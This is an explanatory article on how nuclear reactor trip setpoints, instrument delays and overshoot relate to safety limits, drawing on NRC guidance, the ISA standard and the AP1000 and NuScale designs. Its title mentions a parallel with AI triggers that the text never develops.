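# Response time and rate of change in reactor trip setpoints, and the parallel with AI triggers

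## What happens between a reactor reaching its trip point and its power falling?

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor by inserting its control rods, which absorb neutrons so that the chain reaction dies away. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core during operation. Instruments measure the reactor's power, the pressure, temperature and flow of its coolant, and several water levels. Each of these variables has a trip setpoint, the measured value at which an instrument channel sends a trip signal. When enough channels send one, the protection system automatically cuts the current to the magnets and the rods drop. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse RPS System Description* lists sixteen trip signals for a representative plant. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

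The whole sequence takes a few seconds. For much of that time the variable that set it off keeps moving in the wrong direction.

### What a trip has to prevent

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) covers the technical conditions attached to a reactor licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The text in force in July 2026, given in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, defines a safety limit as a limit on an important process variable that protects a physical barrier that guards against the uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If a variable passes its safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and wait for permission to restart.

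The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005) explain how each of these metal barriers could fail at a Westinghouse plant. The cladding around the fuel stays only slightly hotter than boiling water as long as bubbles form on its surface and carry the heat away. With too much power, or too little pressure or flow, a film of steam covers the cladding instead. Heat transfer then drops sharply, the cladding heats up, and its zirconium reacts with water and weakens. The fuel pellets inside must also stay below their melting point, because a pellet that melts at the centre expands and can split the cladding. The coolant system has a design pressure of 2,500 pounds per square inch and a limit 10 per cent higher, at 2,750.

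Where a variable has a safety limit, the same regulation requires the operator to choose a trip setpoint so that automatic action "will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded". A setpoint exactly at the safety limit would break this rule even with a perfect instrument, because when the trip was triggered the rods would still be above the core and the variable would be moving past the limit.

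### One trip from start to finish

Suppose a four-loop Westinghouse plant is running at full power when its turbine stops taking steam, and the turbine signal that would normally trip the reactor fails. The reactor keeps producing heat, but the turbine no longer draws it off. The coolant warms and expands, and the pressure rises in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure of the whole coolant system. Engineers call a steady rise like this a ramp and state it as an amount per second.

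Four pressure transmitters, one for each channel, sense the rise through narrow tubes connected to the pressuriser. Their output trails the true pressure, and the delay can be a lag or dead time. With a lag, the output approaches the true value exponentially, and the time constant is how long it takes to close about 63 per cent of the gap after a sudden change. During a long ramp, the output of an instrument with a lag eventually changes at the same rate as the true value, one time constant behind it. Dead time is a fixed delay during which the output doesn't change. A relay has dead time because the current in its coil takes a moment to change and its contacts take a moment to move.

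Most real devices have both a lag and a dead time. *The Measurement and Analysis of the Dynamic Response of Alarm Units* (Hinds, 1999) calculates the response of an alarm unit, the device in Canadian CANDU reactors that compares a signal with its setpoint and opens a relay. With a lag of 20 milliseconds in the amplifier and a dead time of 10 milliseconds in the relay, the unit responds to a slow ramp in 30 milliseconds, the sum of the two. It responds to a fast ramp in only 24 milliseconds, because the signal crosses the setpoint before the lag has fully developed. A sudden jump to just 5 per cent above the setpoint takes about 70 milliseconds to register, because the amplifier's output slows as it approaches its final value, while a jump to more than twice the setpoint takes a little over 20. The delay of a device with a lag therefore depends partly on how the signal changes, so a response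 time means little without its test conditions. The slow ramp is the convenient reference because the delay then depends only on the device.

The signal next passes through electronics that scale it, filter out noise and, for some trips, combine it with other measurements. Filtering adds lag. In newer plants the electronics first digitize the signal, and sampling and computing also take time. A device called a bistable then compares the result with the trip setpoint and switches when the signal crosses it.

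The reactor trips only when the bistables in two of the four pressure channels have switched, so a single faulty transmitter can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. This adds a little delay, because the trip cannot happen until the second channel has responded. CANDU plants use two-out-of-three voting in two separate shutdown systems, one of which drops rods while the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The AP1000, a later Westinghouse design, uses two rounds of voting. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, each of its four divisions separately counts the switched channels, and the reactor trips when at least two divisions signal a trip.

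After the vote, the logic opens the reactor trip breakers. Older Westinghouse plants have two, one for each of two parallel logic trains, and opening either is enough. Each breaker has two release mechanisms: an undervoltage coil, which holds the breaker closed until the coil loses power, and a shunt coil, which forces the breaker open when the coil receives power. The open breaker cuts the supply to the rod drives, the magnets release, and 40 to 60 clusters of rods fall into the core under gravity, without needing a motor to start or a valve to open.

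Fission power starts to fall as the rods enter the core. Pressure starts to fall later, because heat stored in the fuel keeps flowing into the coolant and radioactive fission products keep giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. Under the regulation, the event is over when the pressure has peaked below its safety limit.

### Where the official response time starts and stops

The formal response time covers only the middle of this sequence. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants (2021 edition) define it as the time from when the variable passes its trip setpoint at the sensor until the stationary gripper coils, the electromagnets that hold up the rods, lose voltage. The interval includes sensor lag, signal processing, comparison, voting and the opening of the breakers.

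It excludes any delay before the change reaches the sensor. A temperature detector in the pipe leaving the reactor cannot register hotter water until it arrives from the core, and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes a correction to the temperature signals for this transit time. It also excludes everything after the coils lose their voltage. The magnetic field has to decay before the grippers let go, and then the rods have to fall, which takes far longer than most of the electronic steps. Safety engineers count that fall separately.

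The end point is a convention, and the same specifications set a different one for other equipment. For emergency pumps and valves, the NRC measures until the valves have reached their positions and the pumps their working pressure, and includes the starting time of a diesel generator if the equipment depends on one. The response times of a reactor trip and an emergency pump therefore measure different things, because only the pump's includes the mechanical work.

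Plants do not need a separate time limit for each step in the interval. McCool (2020) explained to the regulator in *Supplement to License Amendment Request (LAR) 20-001* that the accident analyses for Comanche Peak, a two-unit plant in Texas, use only the total time from setpoint to loss of coil voltage. The plant must show that the actual total does not exceed the assumed one. Engineers may test the chain in overlapping sections and add the results, and they may use approved standard values instead of tests for some components. Comanche Peak excludes its neutron detectors from these tests, partly because a realistic test signal is hard to produce and partly because the detectors respond almost instantly. A trip on neutron flux, which tracks reactor power directly, therefore has a shorter sensor delay than a trip on temperature or pressure.

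### How far below the safety limit the setpoint lies

Two further terms connect the setpoint with the safety limit. The analytical limit is the value of the measured variable at which the accident analysis assumes that the channel calls for a trip. The analysts start from that value, add the delays, and show that the variable still turns round in time. The total loop uncertainty is the combined measurement error that engineers allow for between the analytical limit and the setpoint. For a rising variable such as pressure, the levels lie in this order:

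| Level, from lowest to highest | Meaning | What the gap above it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operating band | Values the variable takes in ordinary running | Ordinary swings, so that the reactor does not trip needlessly |
| Trip setpoint | Measured value at which the channel calls for a trip | Total loop uncertainty |
| Analytical limit | Value at which the accident analysis assumes that call | Further travel while the trip takes effect |
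| Safety limit | Limit that protects a barrier | |

For a variable that is dangerous when it falls, such as coolant flow, the order is reversed.

The allowance for error exists because nobody can know exactly where a channel will trip. The NRC's draft guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014) distinguishes the setpoint, a fixed number, from the actual trip point, the value at which the channel trips on a given occasion. The actual trip point varies around the setpoint as instruments drift and their surroundings change. Engineers size each random error so that the allowance covers 95 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence. Because errors are equally likely in either direction, the draft puts the chance that measurement error alone carries the trip past the analytical limit at no more than 2.5 per cent.

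The final guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard for these calculations, the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018). The standard's preface reports that setpoints drifted out of compliance many times, most often because the margin was too small to cover the instrument's inaccuracy and the effects of its surroundings. Some plants had chosen a setpoint equal to the licensed limit, which left no margin.

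A very low setpoint would also be a problem, because ordinary disturbances would reach it and cause needless shutdowns. Where the full allowance would cause too many false trips, the NRC staff recommended better instruments or more frequent calibration, and strongly advised against shrinking the allowance.

Total loop uncertainty determines how far the actual trip point may stray, but how far the variable travels past that point depends on time. On a steady ramp, the extra distance is roughly the rate of rise multiplied by the delay, so a pressure that climbs twice as fast goes twice as far before the rods begin to fall. With the same instruments and setpoint, a gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit that is ample for a slow event can be too small for a fast one. To choose a setpoint that meets regulations, engineers therefore need to know how long the trip takes and the fastest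 rise it must handle.

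## How far does a reactor overshoot its trip point during the delay?

The overshoot is how far a variable goes past its setpoint before the protective action reverses it. It depends on both the length of the delay and how the variable rises. If power rises linearly, each second of delay adds the same amount to the overshoot. During start-up, however, power can rise exponentially, so that each second of delay multiplies it by the same factor, and two or three seconds can take it to ten times the setpoint.

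### A steady ramp

If power rises at a steady rate r, in per cent of rated power per second, it rises by r × d during a dead time of d seconds.

A lag takes a little more work. An instrument with time constant τ changes its output at a speed equal to the gap between the true value and the output, divided by τ. The gap is zero at the start of the ramp and widens until the output, too, is rising at rate r. It has then reached r × τ and stops growing. Before that, at a time t after the ramp began, the gap is

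r × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The part in brackets reaches 0.98 after four time constants. Once the ramp has lasted that long, the two delays simply add:

true value when the trip signal takes effect = setpoint + r × (τ + d)

If the channel contains several lags in a row, τ is the sum of their time constants.

Hinds tested this relation on a circuit with one, two or three amplifier stages and a relay. He fed the circuit voltage ramps of different speeds and recorded the voltage at which the relay switched. The readings fell on a straight line when plotted against ramp speed. The line's slope is the response time, and its value at zero speed is the setpoint. The measured response times were 78, 99 and 115 milliseconds for the three versions, each within 5 per cent of the value Hinds had calculated from the components.

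In an invented example, power climbs by 2 per cent of rated power per second, and the trip channel has a lag of 0.5 seconds and a dead time of 0.5 seconds. Each delay adds 1 percentage point of overshoot, so with a setpoint of 110 per cent, the magnets release the rods at 112 per cent. If the ramp starts close enough to the setpoint for the channel's output to reach it in half a second, the lag has not fully developed and the overshoot is only 1.6 points. A ramp five times as steep would overshoot by 10 points if it lasted long enough for the lag to develop. Power can continue to climb while the rods fall.

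### An exponential rise

The neutrons from one generation of fissions cause the next. At low power, if each generation is larger than the last by a fixed proportion, the reactor's power grows exponentially. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* gives the power after time t as the starting power multiplied by e^(t/T), where T is the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.718). The period depends on the reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from exact balance. Engineers measure reactivity in pcm, or hundred-thousandths. According to the manual, adding 175 pcm to a balanced reactor makes the power grow tenfold every minute, which corresponds to a period of 26 seconds.

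During a dead time d the power grows by a factor of e^(d/T). For the lag, the useful fact is that after the first moments the output grows with the same period as the true power and stays a constant fraction of it. An output y that grows with period T rises at a speed of y/T. The lag also fixes that speed, at (x − y)/τ, where x is the true power. Setting the two equal gives x = y × (1 + τ/T). When the output reaches the setpoint, the true power is therefore already higher by the factor (1 + τ/T), and the dead time multiplies it again:

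true value when the trip signal takes effect = setpoint × (1 + τ/T) × e^(d/T)

A second invented example shows how sharply the overshoot depends on the period. The lag is 0.5 seconds, and the dead time is 2 seconds, which this time includes the travel of the rods. For simplicity, the example assumes that the rods have no effect until the end of their travel and then stop the rise at once, although real rods take effect gradually. The limit on true power is 120 per cent of rated power.

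| Reactor period | Peak power as a multiple of the trip value | The same multiple if the rise were a straight line | Highest trip value that keeps the peak to 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 1.03 | 1.03 | 117% |
| 26 s | 1.10 | 1.10 | 109% |
| 10 s | 1.28 | 1.25 | 94% |
| 5 s | 1.64 | 1.50 | 73% |
| 1 s | 11.1 | 3.5 | 11% |

The third column assumes that power keeps rising at the rate it had when it passed the trip value. This is a good approximation when the period is long compared with the delay, so the ramp formula is adequate in those cases. At a period of 1 second, it gives less than a third of the peak.

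On a long ramp, a second of lag adds the same overshoot as a second of dead time, but the two differ when power grows exponentially. On a 1-second period, with a total delay of 2.5 seconds, power reaches 3.5 times the trip point if the delay is all lag and about 12 times if it is all dead time, because a lagging instrument registers part of the growth as it happens. An engineer who does not know how a delay divides between the two can count it all as dead time, which at worst overestimates the overshoot.

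In a more realistic case, Baek, Cuadra and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Reactivity Insertion Accidents for the NIST Research Reactor*, calculated what would happen if an operator at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept withdrawing the control arms during start-up. The reactor's normal power is 20 megawatts. The power starts at 100 watts and rises almost exponentially as the arms add 50 pcm of reactivity every second. The reactor trips at 26 megawatts, but the power peaks at between 37.6 and 42.0 megawatts, or 1.45 to 1.62 times the trip value, depending on the fuel and the stage of the fuel cycle. The peaks are higher at the end of the cycle, when the arms start their swing from fully withdrawn and absorb few neutrons in the first part of it.

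*Impact on Safety of the Conversion of the NIST Research Reactor* (Diamond, Baek and colleagues, 2014) sets out deliberately pessimistic assumptions for this kind of calculation. The model leaves out the temperature effects that would slow the rise in power and ignores a separate trip on reactor period that works below 2 megawatts. It also puts the power trip at 130 per cent of normal power, although the real setting is 125 per cent.

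Even so, the overshoot does no damage in the calculation. The reactor's safety limit is the temperature at which the fuel cladding might blister, about 723 kelvin for the existing fuel. The cladding stays near 400 kelvin because power at twice its normal level lasts too briefly to heat it to the limit. An overshoot in the measured variable therefore doesn't always bring the reactor proportionally closer to its safety limit.

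### Why the setpoint cannot simply be lower

Tripping earlier compensates for overshoot when power rises slowly, but with faster rises the reactor would shut down before it reached full power. In the invented example, this happens at any period shorter than about 14 seconds. The trip would have to come at 94 per cent of full power for a 10-second period and at 11 per cent for a 1-second period. Allowing for instrument error would lower these setpoints further. With the NIST figures, keeping the worst peak down to 26 megawatts would likewise require a trip at roughly 16 megawatts, which is 80 per cent of the reactor's normal operating power.

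Any extra allowance for slow equipment makes the conflict worse. In chemical plants and similar industries, engineers often express the margin as time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the time between the trip point and the hazard. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary, and calculates that it amounts to letting the equipment slow down by 7 per cent a year for ten years. With the invented 10-second period, a response of 2.5 seconds would need a 5-second margin under this rule, and the setpoint would fall from 94 to about 73 per cent.

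A lower setpoint also gains little time when the rise is fast. Halving it brings the trip forward by about 0.7 of a period, which is 7 seconds on a 10-second period but only 0.7 seconds on a 1-second period. The power rises faster still in the start-up accident in the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. As the control rods withdraw, it climbs from a billionth of its rated value to 35 per cent in 10.4 seconds, with an average period of about half a second. The nominal setpoint for this trip is 25 per cent, and the analysts raised it to 35 to allow for error. They describe the effect of such errors on the rod release time as negligible. At the average period, the power takes less than 0.2 seconds to rise from 25 to 35 per cent.

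Plants avoid part of the conflict by using different setpoints at different stages of operation. The AP1000 has three flux trips for start-up, each covering a higher power range than the last, and the 25 per cent trip is the highest. Operators may bypass that trip once power has passed about 10 per cent, and the protection system reinstates it automatically when power falls back. The plant can therefore use a low setpoint when nobody intends the reactor to be at high power, without preventing full-power operation later.

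The design also includes a milder action that starts below some of the trip points. At a high flux reading, the rod control system stops withdrawing rods, which may end the rise without a shutdown. One channel can trigger this block, whereas a trip needs two, presumably because a false alarm does much less harm when it only stops rod withdrawal.

Neither measure solves the problem near full power. The setpoint there must be above the ordinary swings in power and below the limit by at least the overshoot. If the reactor period is short enough, no setpoint meets both conditions. A fixed setpoint can protect a reactor at full power only if something else keeps the rise slow or the trip also responds to how fast the power is changing.

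### Why full-power ramps are closer to linear

At full power, Doppler feedback does much to slow the rise in power. As power rises, the fuel heats up, and hotter uranium-238 captures more neutrons without fission, which reduces the reactivity almost at once.

The NRC manual uses an illustrative figure of 10 pcm of reactivity lost for each extra per cent of power. If the control rods move out far enough to add 20 pcm and then stop, power therefore rises by about 2 per cent, which brings the chain reaction back into balance. If the turbine takes no more steam than before, the coolant then warms up, which normally reduces reactivity further and returns power to its starting level. If the rods instead keep moving and add 20 pcm every second, power has to keep rising by about 2 per cent a second for the feedback to offset the added reactivity. A steady withdrawal therefore produces a roughly steady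 rise in power, after a few seconds in which the rise accelerates.

At start-up this brake is missing. Power can double from 100 watts to 200, and double again many times, before the fuel warms noticeably.

The coolant's contribution is less dependable than the fuel's. Warmer water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they readily cause fission, which lowers the reactivity. But operators dissolve boron, a neutron absorber, in the water, and when the water expands, some of the boron leaves the core with it. Above about 1,400 parts per million of boron, warming the water raises the reactivity. According to the manual, the fuel's effect is always negative and stronger than the coolant's, so the power does not rise uncontrollably.

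Feedback greatly slows the rise in power in the AP1000 analysis of a fast rod withdrawal at full power. The rods add 75 pcm every second, and power takes 6.6 seconds to rise from 100 to the assumed trip value of 118 per cent. By then the rods have added nearly 500 pcm. In a cold reactor with no feedback, about a third of that reactivity would multiply the power tenfold every minute.

Power rises by an average of 2.7 percentage points per second. The rods begin to fall 0.9 seconds after power reaches the trip value, so at the average rate it would be about 2.5 points higher by then, or a little over 120 per cent. This rough estimate is probably low, because power tends to rise faster as the withdrawal continues.

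### Why pressure behaves differently

The speed at which pressure rises depends mainly on how much more heat the reactor makes than the steam generators remove. It hardly depends on how high the pressure already is, so pressure does not multiply itself as neutrons do. According to the NRC manual, pressure also has only a slight effect on reactivity, which can be positive or negative depending on the boron. The ramp formula therefore suits pressure well during the delay. At an illustrative rate of 40 pounds per square inch each second, a total delay of 1.5 seconds would add 60 pounds per square inch.

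Stored heat keeps the pressure rising after the rods take effect, so the formula gives only the first part of the overshoot. Analysts have to calculate the rest with a model of the whole plant.

Valves can also change how fast pressure or temperature rises before the trip. In some of the AP1000's slower rod withdrawals from part power, safety valves on the pressuriser open first and limit the pressure. This brings forward the overtemperature trip, whose setpoint depends on both coolant temperature and pressure. Safety valves on the steam generators have the opposite effect. When they open, they remove heat, so the coolant warms more slowly and the overtemperature trip comes later, with less margin left to protect the fuel. Slowing the rise can therefore make the outcome slightly worse if the trip relies on that rise to detect the fault.

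Partly for such reasons, plants rely on more than one variable. If the AP1000 loses its electrical load without an immediate turbine trip, high pressure, high water level in the pressuriser and overtemperature can each trip the reactor.

### Sizing the margin for the fastest transient

Engineers size the margin for the fastest transient that the accident analysis relies on the trip to stop. The setpoint is fixed but the speed of the rise varies between accidents, so a margin sized for a typical fault would be too small in severe ones.

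Designers therefore have to account for the fastest credible rise, and they can limit it. The power supply to the AP1000's rod drives allows no more than two groups of rods to withdraw at once, at no more than 45 inches a minute. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* assumes a rate of reactivity addition greater than the worst pair of groups could produce at that speed. Diluting the boron in the coolant also raises reactivity, but more slowly. In some faults, such as the sudden ejection of a rod, the power peaks before any rod can fall, so the size of the gap matters much less than the feedback.

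The fastest rise in power produces the largest overshoot, but not always the smallest margin against a steam film forming on the cladding. When power rises quickly, the flux trip can act before much of the heat has passed from the fuel into the coolant. In a slow rise, the fuel and coolant heat up together. In the AP1000 analysis of withdrawals from full power, the margin was smallest at the lower speeds, where the overtemperature trip ends the event. For withdrawals from 10 per cent power with strong feedback, it was smallest at the higher speeds, where the overshoot is greatest.

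They therefore ran the calculation for a range of speeds up to 110 pcm per second and checked that at least one trip covered each part of the range. In the slow example from full power, the rods add 3 pcm per second, and the reactor reaches the overtemperature trip point only after 508 seconds. The rods begin to fall 2.0 seconds later. This delay is more than twice as long as in the fast case, but at this speed the extra second adds only 3 pcm.

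## Is the delay counted in the accident analysis or in the setpoint?

The accident analysis usually includes the delay. Analysts add it between the time the variable reaches its analytical limit and the time the rods start to fall, so the engineers who later calculate the setpoint don't have to allow for it again. Alternatively, the analysts can leave the delay out, and the setpoint engineers can lower the setpoint by the amount the variable changes during the delay.

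Counting the delay in either the accident analysis or the setpoint can protect the plant, but only if the groups responsible for each know which method applies. The rods fall too late if neither group counts the delay, and the setpoint moves needlessly close to normal operating values if both do.

### Two ways to count the same delay

In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021), an anonymous commenter outlines the usual procedure. Analysts allow for the delay, find the most extreme value each plant variable reaches, and compare these values with the safety limits. If a value goes beyond its safety limit, they can lower the analytical limit and repeat the calculation. A long delay can therefore lead to a lower analytical limit.

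The setpoint engineers take the analytical limit as their starting point. Under the International Society of Automation (ISA) standard, the highest acceptable setpoint for a rising variable is

setpoint = analytical limit − total loop uncertainty

This formula has no separate term for the delay. Engineers who want to count the delay at this stage have to add one:

setpoint = analytical limit − total loop uncertainty − r × d

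Here r is the fastest rate of rise and d is the total delay. The analysts can assume that the magnets release the rods when the variable reaches the analytical limit, because the lower setpoint already accounts for the delay.

In an invented example, pressure rises by 40 pounds per square inch (psi) each second, the total delay is 1.5 seconds, and the measurement error is at most 30 psi. In a model of the plant, the pressure peaks below its safety limit if the magnets release the rods before it exceeds 2,460 psi. The pressure rises by 60 psi during the delay.

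| Where the engineers count the delay | Analytical limit (psi) | Setpoint (psi) | Highest pressure at rod release (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the analysis | 2,400 | 2,370 | 2,460 |
| In the setpoint | 2,460 | 2,370 | 2,460 |
| In neither | 2,460 | 2,430 | 2,520 |
| In both | 2,400 | 2,310 | 2,400 |

The two correct methods give the same setpoint. When nobody counts the delay, the rods can start to fall 60 psi too late, even though each calculation looks complete on its own. Counting it twice still protects the barrier but moves the setpoint 60 psi closer to normal operation.

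The methods give different results when the rate of pressure rise varies. Suppose a slower fault raises the pressure by only 10 psi per second. With the setpoint at 2,370 psi, the magnets release the rods by the time the pressure reaches 2,415 psi. Analysts who include the delay in their calculation get this figure. Those who rely on the setpoint to cover the delay still assume 2,460 psi, which is 45 psi too pessimistic. The difference matters because slow events sometimes have the least margin, as in some of the rod withdrawals in the *AP1000 Design Control Document*.

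The term r × d also assumes a constant rate of change. It underestimates the change when power grows exponentially, and it ignores a safety valve that opens during the delay. A model of the whole plant can account for both, which is a good reason to count the delay in the accident analysis when there is one. Some setpoints have no such analysis, and the NRC staff's 2014 draft guide told engineers to base the limits for those on the equipment's design requirements. Engineers may then have to count the delay in the setpoint itself.

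### Why a delay is not a random error

Engineers who count the delay in the setpoint have to add its full effect to the total loop uncertainty, because on a rising ramp a delay always makes the instrument read low. Independent random errors partly cancel, so engineers combine those by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

NuScale (2017), an American company that designs small reactors, worked through an example of such a calculation in a draft of its setpoint method. The imaginary channel has eight errors, which the company expresses in per cent of the instrument's calibrated range. Three are random and independent, at 1 per cent each. Two more, of 1.5 and 2 per cent, influence each other, so the engineers add them before squaring:

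√(1² + 1² + 1² + (1.5 + 2)²) = 3.9

Another error, of 2.5 per cent, does not follow a normal distribution and counts in full in both directions. The last two are biases of known direction, +3 and −4 per cent. In total, the instrument could read 9.4 per cent too high or 10.4 per cent too low. If a variable is dangerous when it rises, reading too low delays the trip.

Suppose the delay makes the same channel read a further 2 per cent low during the fastest ramp. If engineers add this in full, the total is 12.4 per cent. If they combine it with the random errors inside the square root, the total is only 10.9 per cent, and about three-quarters of the allowance for the delay is lost.

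Engineers also have to leave the delay allowance out of the as-found tolerance, the largest change in a channel's setpoint that they expect between calibrations. Technicians check whether the setpoint has moved by more than this tolerance when they recalibrate the channel. In the 2014 draft guide, the NRC staff explained that engineers should underestimate the uncertainties in the tolerance rather than overestimate them, because a wide tolerance can hide a fault. When technicians raise the test signal slowly, the delay has almost no effect on the setpoint they measure. If the tolerance in the pressure example included 60 psi for the delay, the setpoint could drift by an extra 60 psi before anyone investigated.

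### What the standard and the regulator require

The wording of the 2018 ISA standard permits both methods, because total loop uncertainty must cover a list of instrument uncertainties "unless they were included in the determination of the analytical limit". The NRC staff quoted this clause in reply to a commenter who had compared the standard with the 2014 draft. Engineers can use the clause to avoid counting an uncertainty twice, but they need to know exactly what the accident analysts included.

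The draft was more specific about time. In it, the NRC staff commented on a passage about dynamic effects in the standard's 2006 edition. They wanted engineers to consider how the variable that matters relates to the one the instrument senses, and how long the protective action takes after the signal. Their examples were the delay in the tube that connects an instrument to the process, the time the physical change takes to reach the instrument, and the time equipment such as a large gate valve needs to operate. If the safety analysis already accounted for a delay, the setpoint calculation should identify the delay and briefly describe how the analysis accounted for it.

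This last request takes little work to meet and directly addresses the main danger, because a reviewer can look up each delay in the written list and see who has counted it. The staff also asked for methods explicit enough that several analysts working independently would reach the same limits.

The NRC never issued that draft in final form. According to the NRC staff, the ISA committee revised the standard after considering the issues the draft raised, and the agency then chose to evaluate the revised standard for endorsement. The final guide, from 2021, contains no separate position on delays and no request to identify those already credited in the safety analysis.

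When the NRC published the guide, it confirmed that plants do not have to follow it. However, plants must comply with the setpoint rule in 10 CFR 50.36, which was still in force in July 2026. If both groups overlook a delay, the plant could violate that rule even if each group follows its own procedure.

Under another safeguard in the 2014 draft, the NRC staff regarded analytical limits as "surrogate safety limits", subject to the same requirements as the safety limits themselves. An engineer who raised the setpoint above an analytical limit could be using margin that the accident analysts had already used.

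### How a delay falls between two calculations

The time hot water takes to reach a temperature detector is easy to overlook because the official response time excludes it. If the plant model calculates the temperature at the core outlet, and the analysts start the response time when that temperature reaches the analytical limit, they assume the change reaches the detector immediately. They must instead either model the temperature at the detector or include the transit time in the assumed delay.

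With digital electronics, the risk is instead that a delay is counted twice. In the 2014 draft, the NRC staff listed time delays among the digital effects that engineers should address in the uncertainty analysis. But signal processing is also part of the official response time, so the accident analysis may already cover the same fraction of a second.

Several commenters later asked for the NRC's final guide to cover particular digital errors. The NRC staff declined because neither the guide nor the standard was meant to address particular types of error. They instead referred the commenters to an ISA recommended practice that covers digital processing in depth. The NRC considers that practice useful but does not endorse it.

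The work is often split between documents as well. For NuScale's US460 design, a plant with up to six small reactors, the analytical limits and delays are in Chapter 15 of the safety report, which covers accidents. The setpoint method is in a separate technical report, which the NRC staff evaluated in *Instrumentation and Controls*, a different chapter of their review. This division is practical because the two tasks need different specialists, but each group has to state clearly what it has included.

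### When the trip and the safety limit concern different variables

For pressure, the setpoint, analytical limit and safety limit can be placed in that order on a single scale, but most trips are less straightforward. The anonymous commenter who outlined the usual procedure objected to the ISA standard's diagram for this reason. The commenter wrote that plants have very few safety limits and that sensors often cannot directly measure the quantities they apply to. A trip on coolant temperature, for example, may protect a limit on something else. In such cases the analytical limit and the safety limit generally apply to different variables, and the commenter wanted the guide to explain this.

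The NRC staff disagreed and changed nothing. They replied that a safety analysis outside the scope of the standard sets both limits, and that the diagram shows them only as reference points. This is a fair defence of the diagram, but the staff did not dispute the commenter's description of how the limits work. A reader who measured the margin on the diagram could still be misled.

NuScale's *US460 Generic Technical Specifications* show why. The core safety limits concern the critical heat flux, the heat flow at which a film of steam begins to insulate the cladding, and the melting of the fuel. There must be at least a 95 per cent probability, with 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest fuel rod stays below the critical heat flux. The same standard applies to melting at the centre of the hottest pellet. Instruments do not measure either condition directly. For the first, analysts calculate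 the ratio of critical to actual heat flux from the power, pressure, temperature and flow.

All four can change during the delay, and some changes help. For instance, a rise in power brings the fuel closer to the limit, while a rise in pressure can move it away. There is no safety limit on power, so the analysts can't find the remaining margin by subtracting the power at the trip from such a limit. They have to follow all the variables together until the heat-flux ratio has passed its lowest point.

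The r × d allowance therefore ensures only that the measured variable has not passed its analytical limit when the magnets release the rods. The accident analysis still has to show that the fuel is safe at that moment and in the seconds that follow.

Pressure is the exception, because the high-pressure trip's analytical limit and the safety limit are both pressures in the pressuriser and can be compared directly. The US460's coolant system has a design pressure of 2,200 psi, and the safety limit is 10 per cent higher, at 2,420 psi.

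### NuScale's limits and delays

NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question* includes a table that lists an analytical limit and an "actuation delay" for each protective signal. The document is a marked-up draft from the NRC's 2024 review. The NRC approved the design in May 2025 (Sampson, 2025, *Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant*). Its staff based their review on an April 2025 revision, so the approved values may differ from those in the draft.

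The first three columns below come from that draft. The rates in the fourth are invented, to show what each delay could mean.

| Signal | Analytical limit | Delay | Rise during the delay at an invented rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power | 115% of rated power | 2.0 s | 4 percentage points at 2 points per second |
| High pressuriser pressure | 2,100 psi | 2.0 s | 80 psi at 40 psi per second |
| High hot coolant temperature | 620°F (327°C) | 8.0 s | 4°F at 0.5°F per second |

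For pressure, the gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit is 320 psi. At the invented rate, the delay uses 80 psi of it, which leaves 240 psi for any further rise after the trip takes effect. Safety valves can also limit the peak. The company's analysts assume no help from several systems that would normally restrain the pressure, including the pressuriser spray, which makes it harder to show that the pressure stays below the safety limit.

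On the power ramp, the reactor would reach 119 per cent power before the trip took effect, if no other signal acted first. A separate trip on the rate of change of power would probably act earlier on a ramp this steep. The 119 per cent figure alone does not determine the distance to the critical heat flux, which also depends on how coolant conditions have changed by then.

The temperature signal has a delay four times as long as the other two. NuScale assigns the same 8.0 seconds to every other temperature-based signal in the table, and 2.0 seconds to most of the pressure-based ones. A long delay is acceptable if the variable changes slowly enough. The extreme case is a signal with an assumed delay of 150 seconds, which detects accidental boron dilution while the reactor is shut down.

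NuScale's engineers noted in 2017, for an earlier design, that analytical limits do not normally account for instrument accuracy. Two footnotes in the US460 table describe exceptions.

When a fault cools the reactor too much, the detectors outside the core measure less than the true power, because colder water is denser and lets fewer neutrons through. The NuScale analysts allow for an uncertainty of 7 per cent when the water beside the core cools by up to 10°F, and add 0.7 per cent for each further degree. If it cools by 20°F, the allowance is 14 per cent, so the true power could be roughly 130 per cent of its rated value when the channel reads 115 per cent.

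This is an instrument error, but the accident analysis covers it. Including it in the total loop uncertainty as well would count it twice, but a setpoint engineer who left it out without checking would be relying on a footnote. The error also behaves a little like a delay, because the reading falls further behind when the water cools faster. The NRC staff asked to see the supporting calculation and sent two rounds of further questions. In the revised footnote, NuScale calls the effect an uncertainty instead of a reduction in detected power. Setpoint engineers also use the term "uncertainty" for their own allowances.

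The other exception is the low water level that starts the emergency core cooling. The table gives a range of 540 to 552 inches for it instead of a single analytical limit, and according to a footnote, this range already accounts for the instrument's uncertainty. The engineers who set that channel need to know this before they add their own allowance.

### Why a limit needs its delay

In the invented pressure example, the magnets had to release the rods by 2,460 psi. With pressure rising at 40 psi per second, an analytical limit of 2,400 psi and a delay of 1.5 seconds meet this condition. So do 2,420 psi and 1 second, or 2,360 psi and 2.5 seconds. Slower equipment is acceptable if the plant can operate with a lower limit, but faster equipment allows a higher one, which leaves more room for normal operation.

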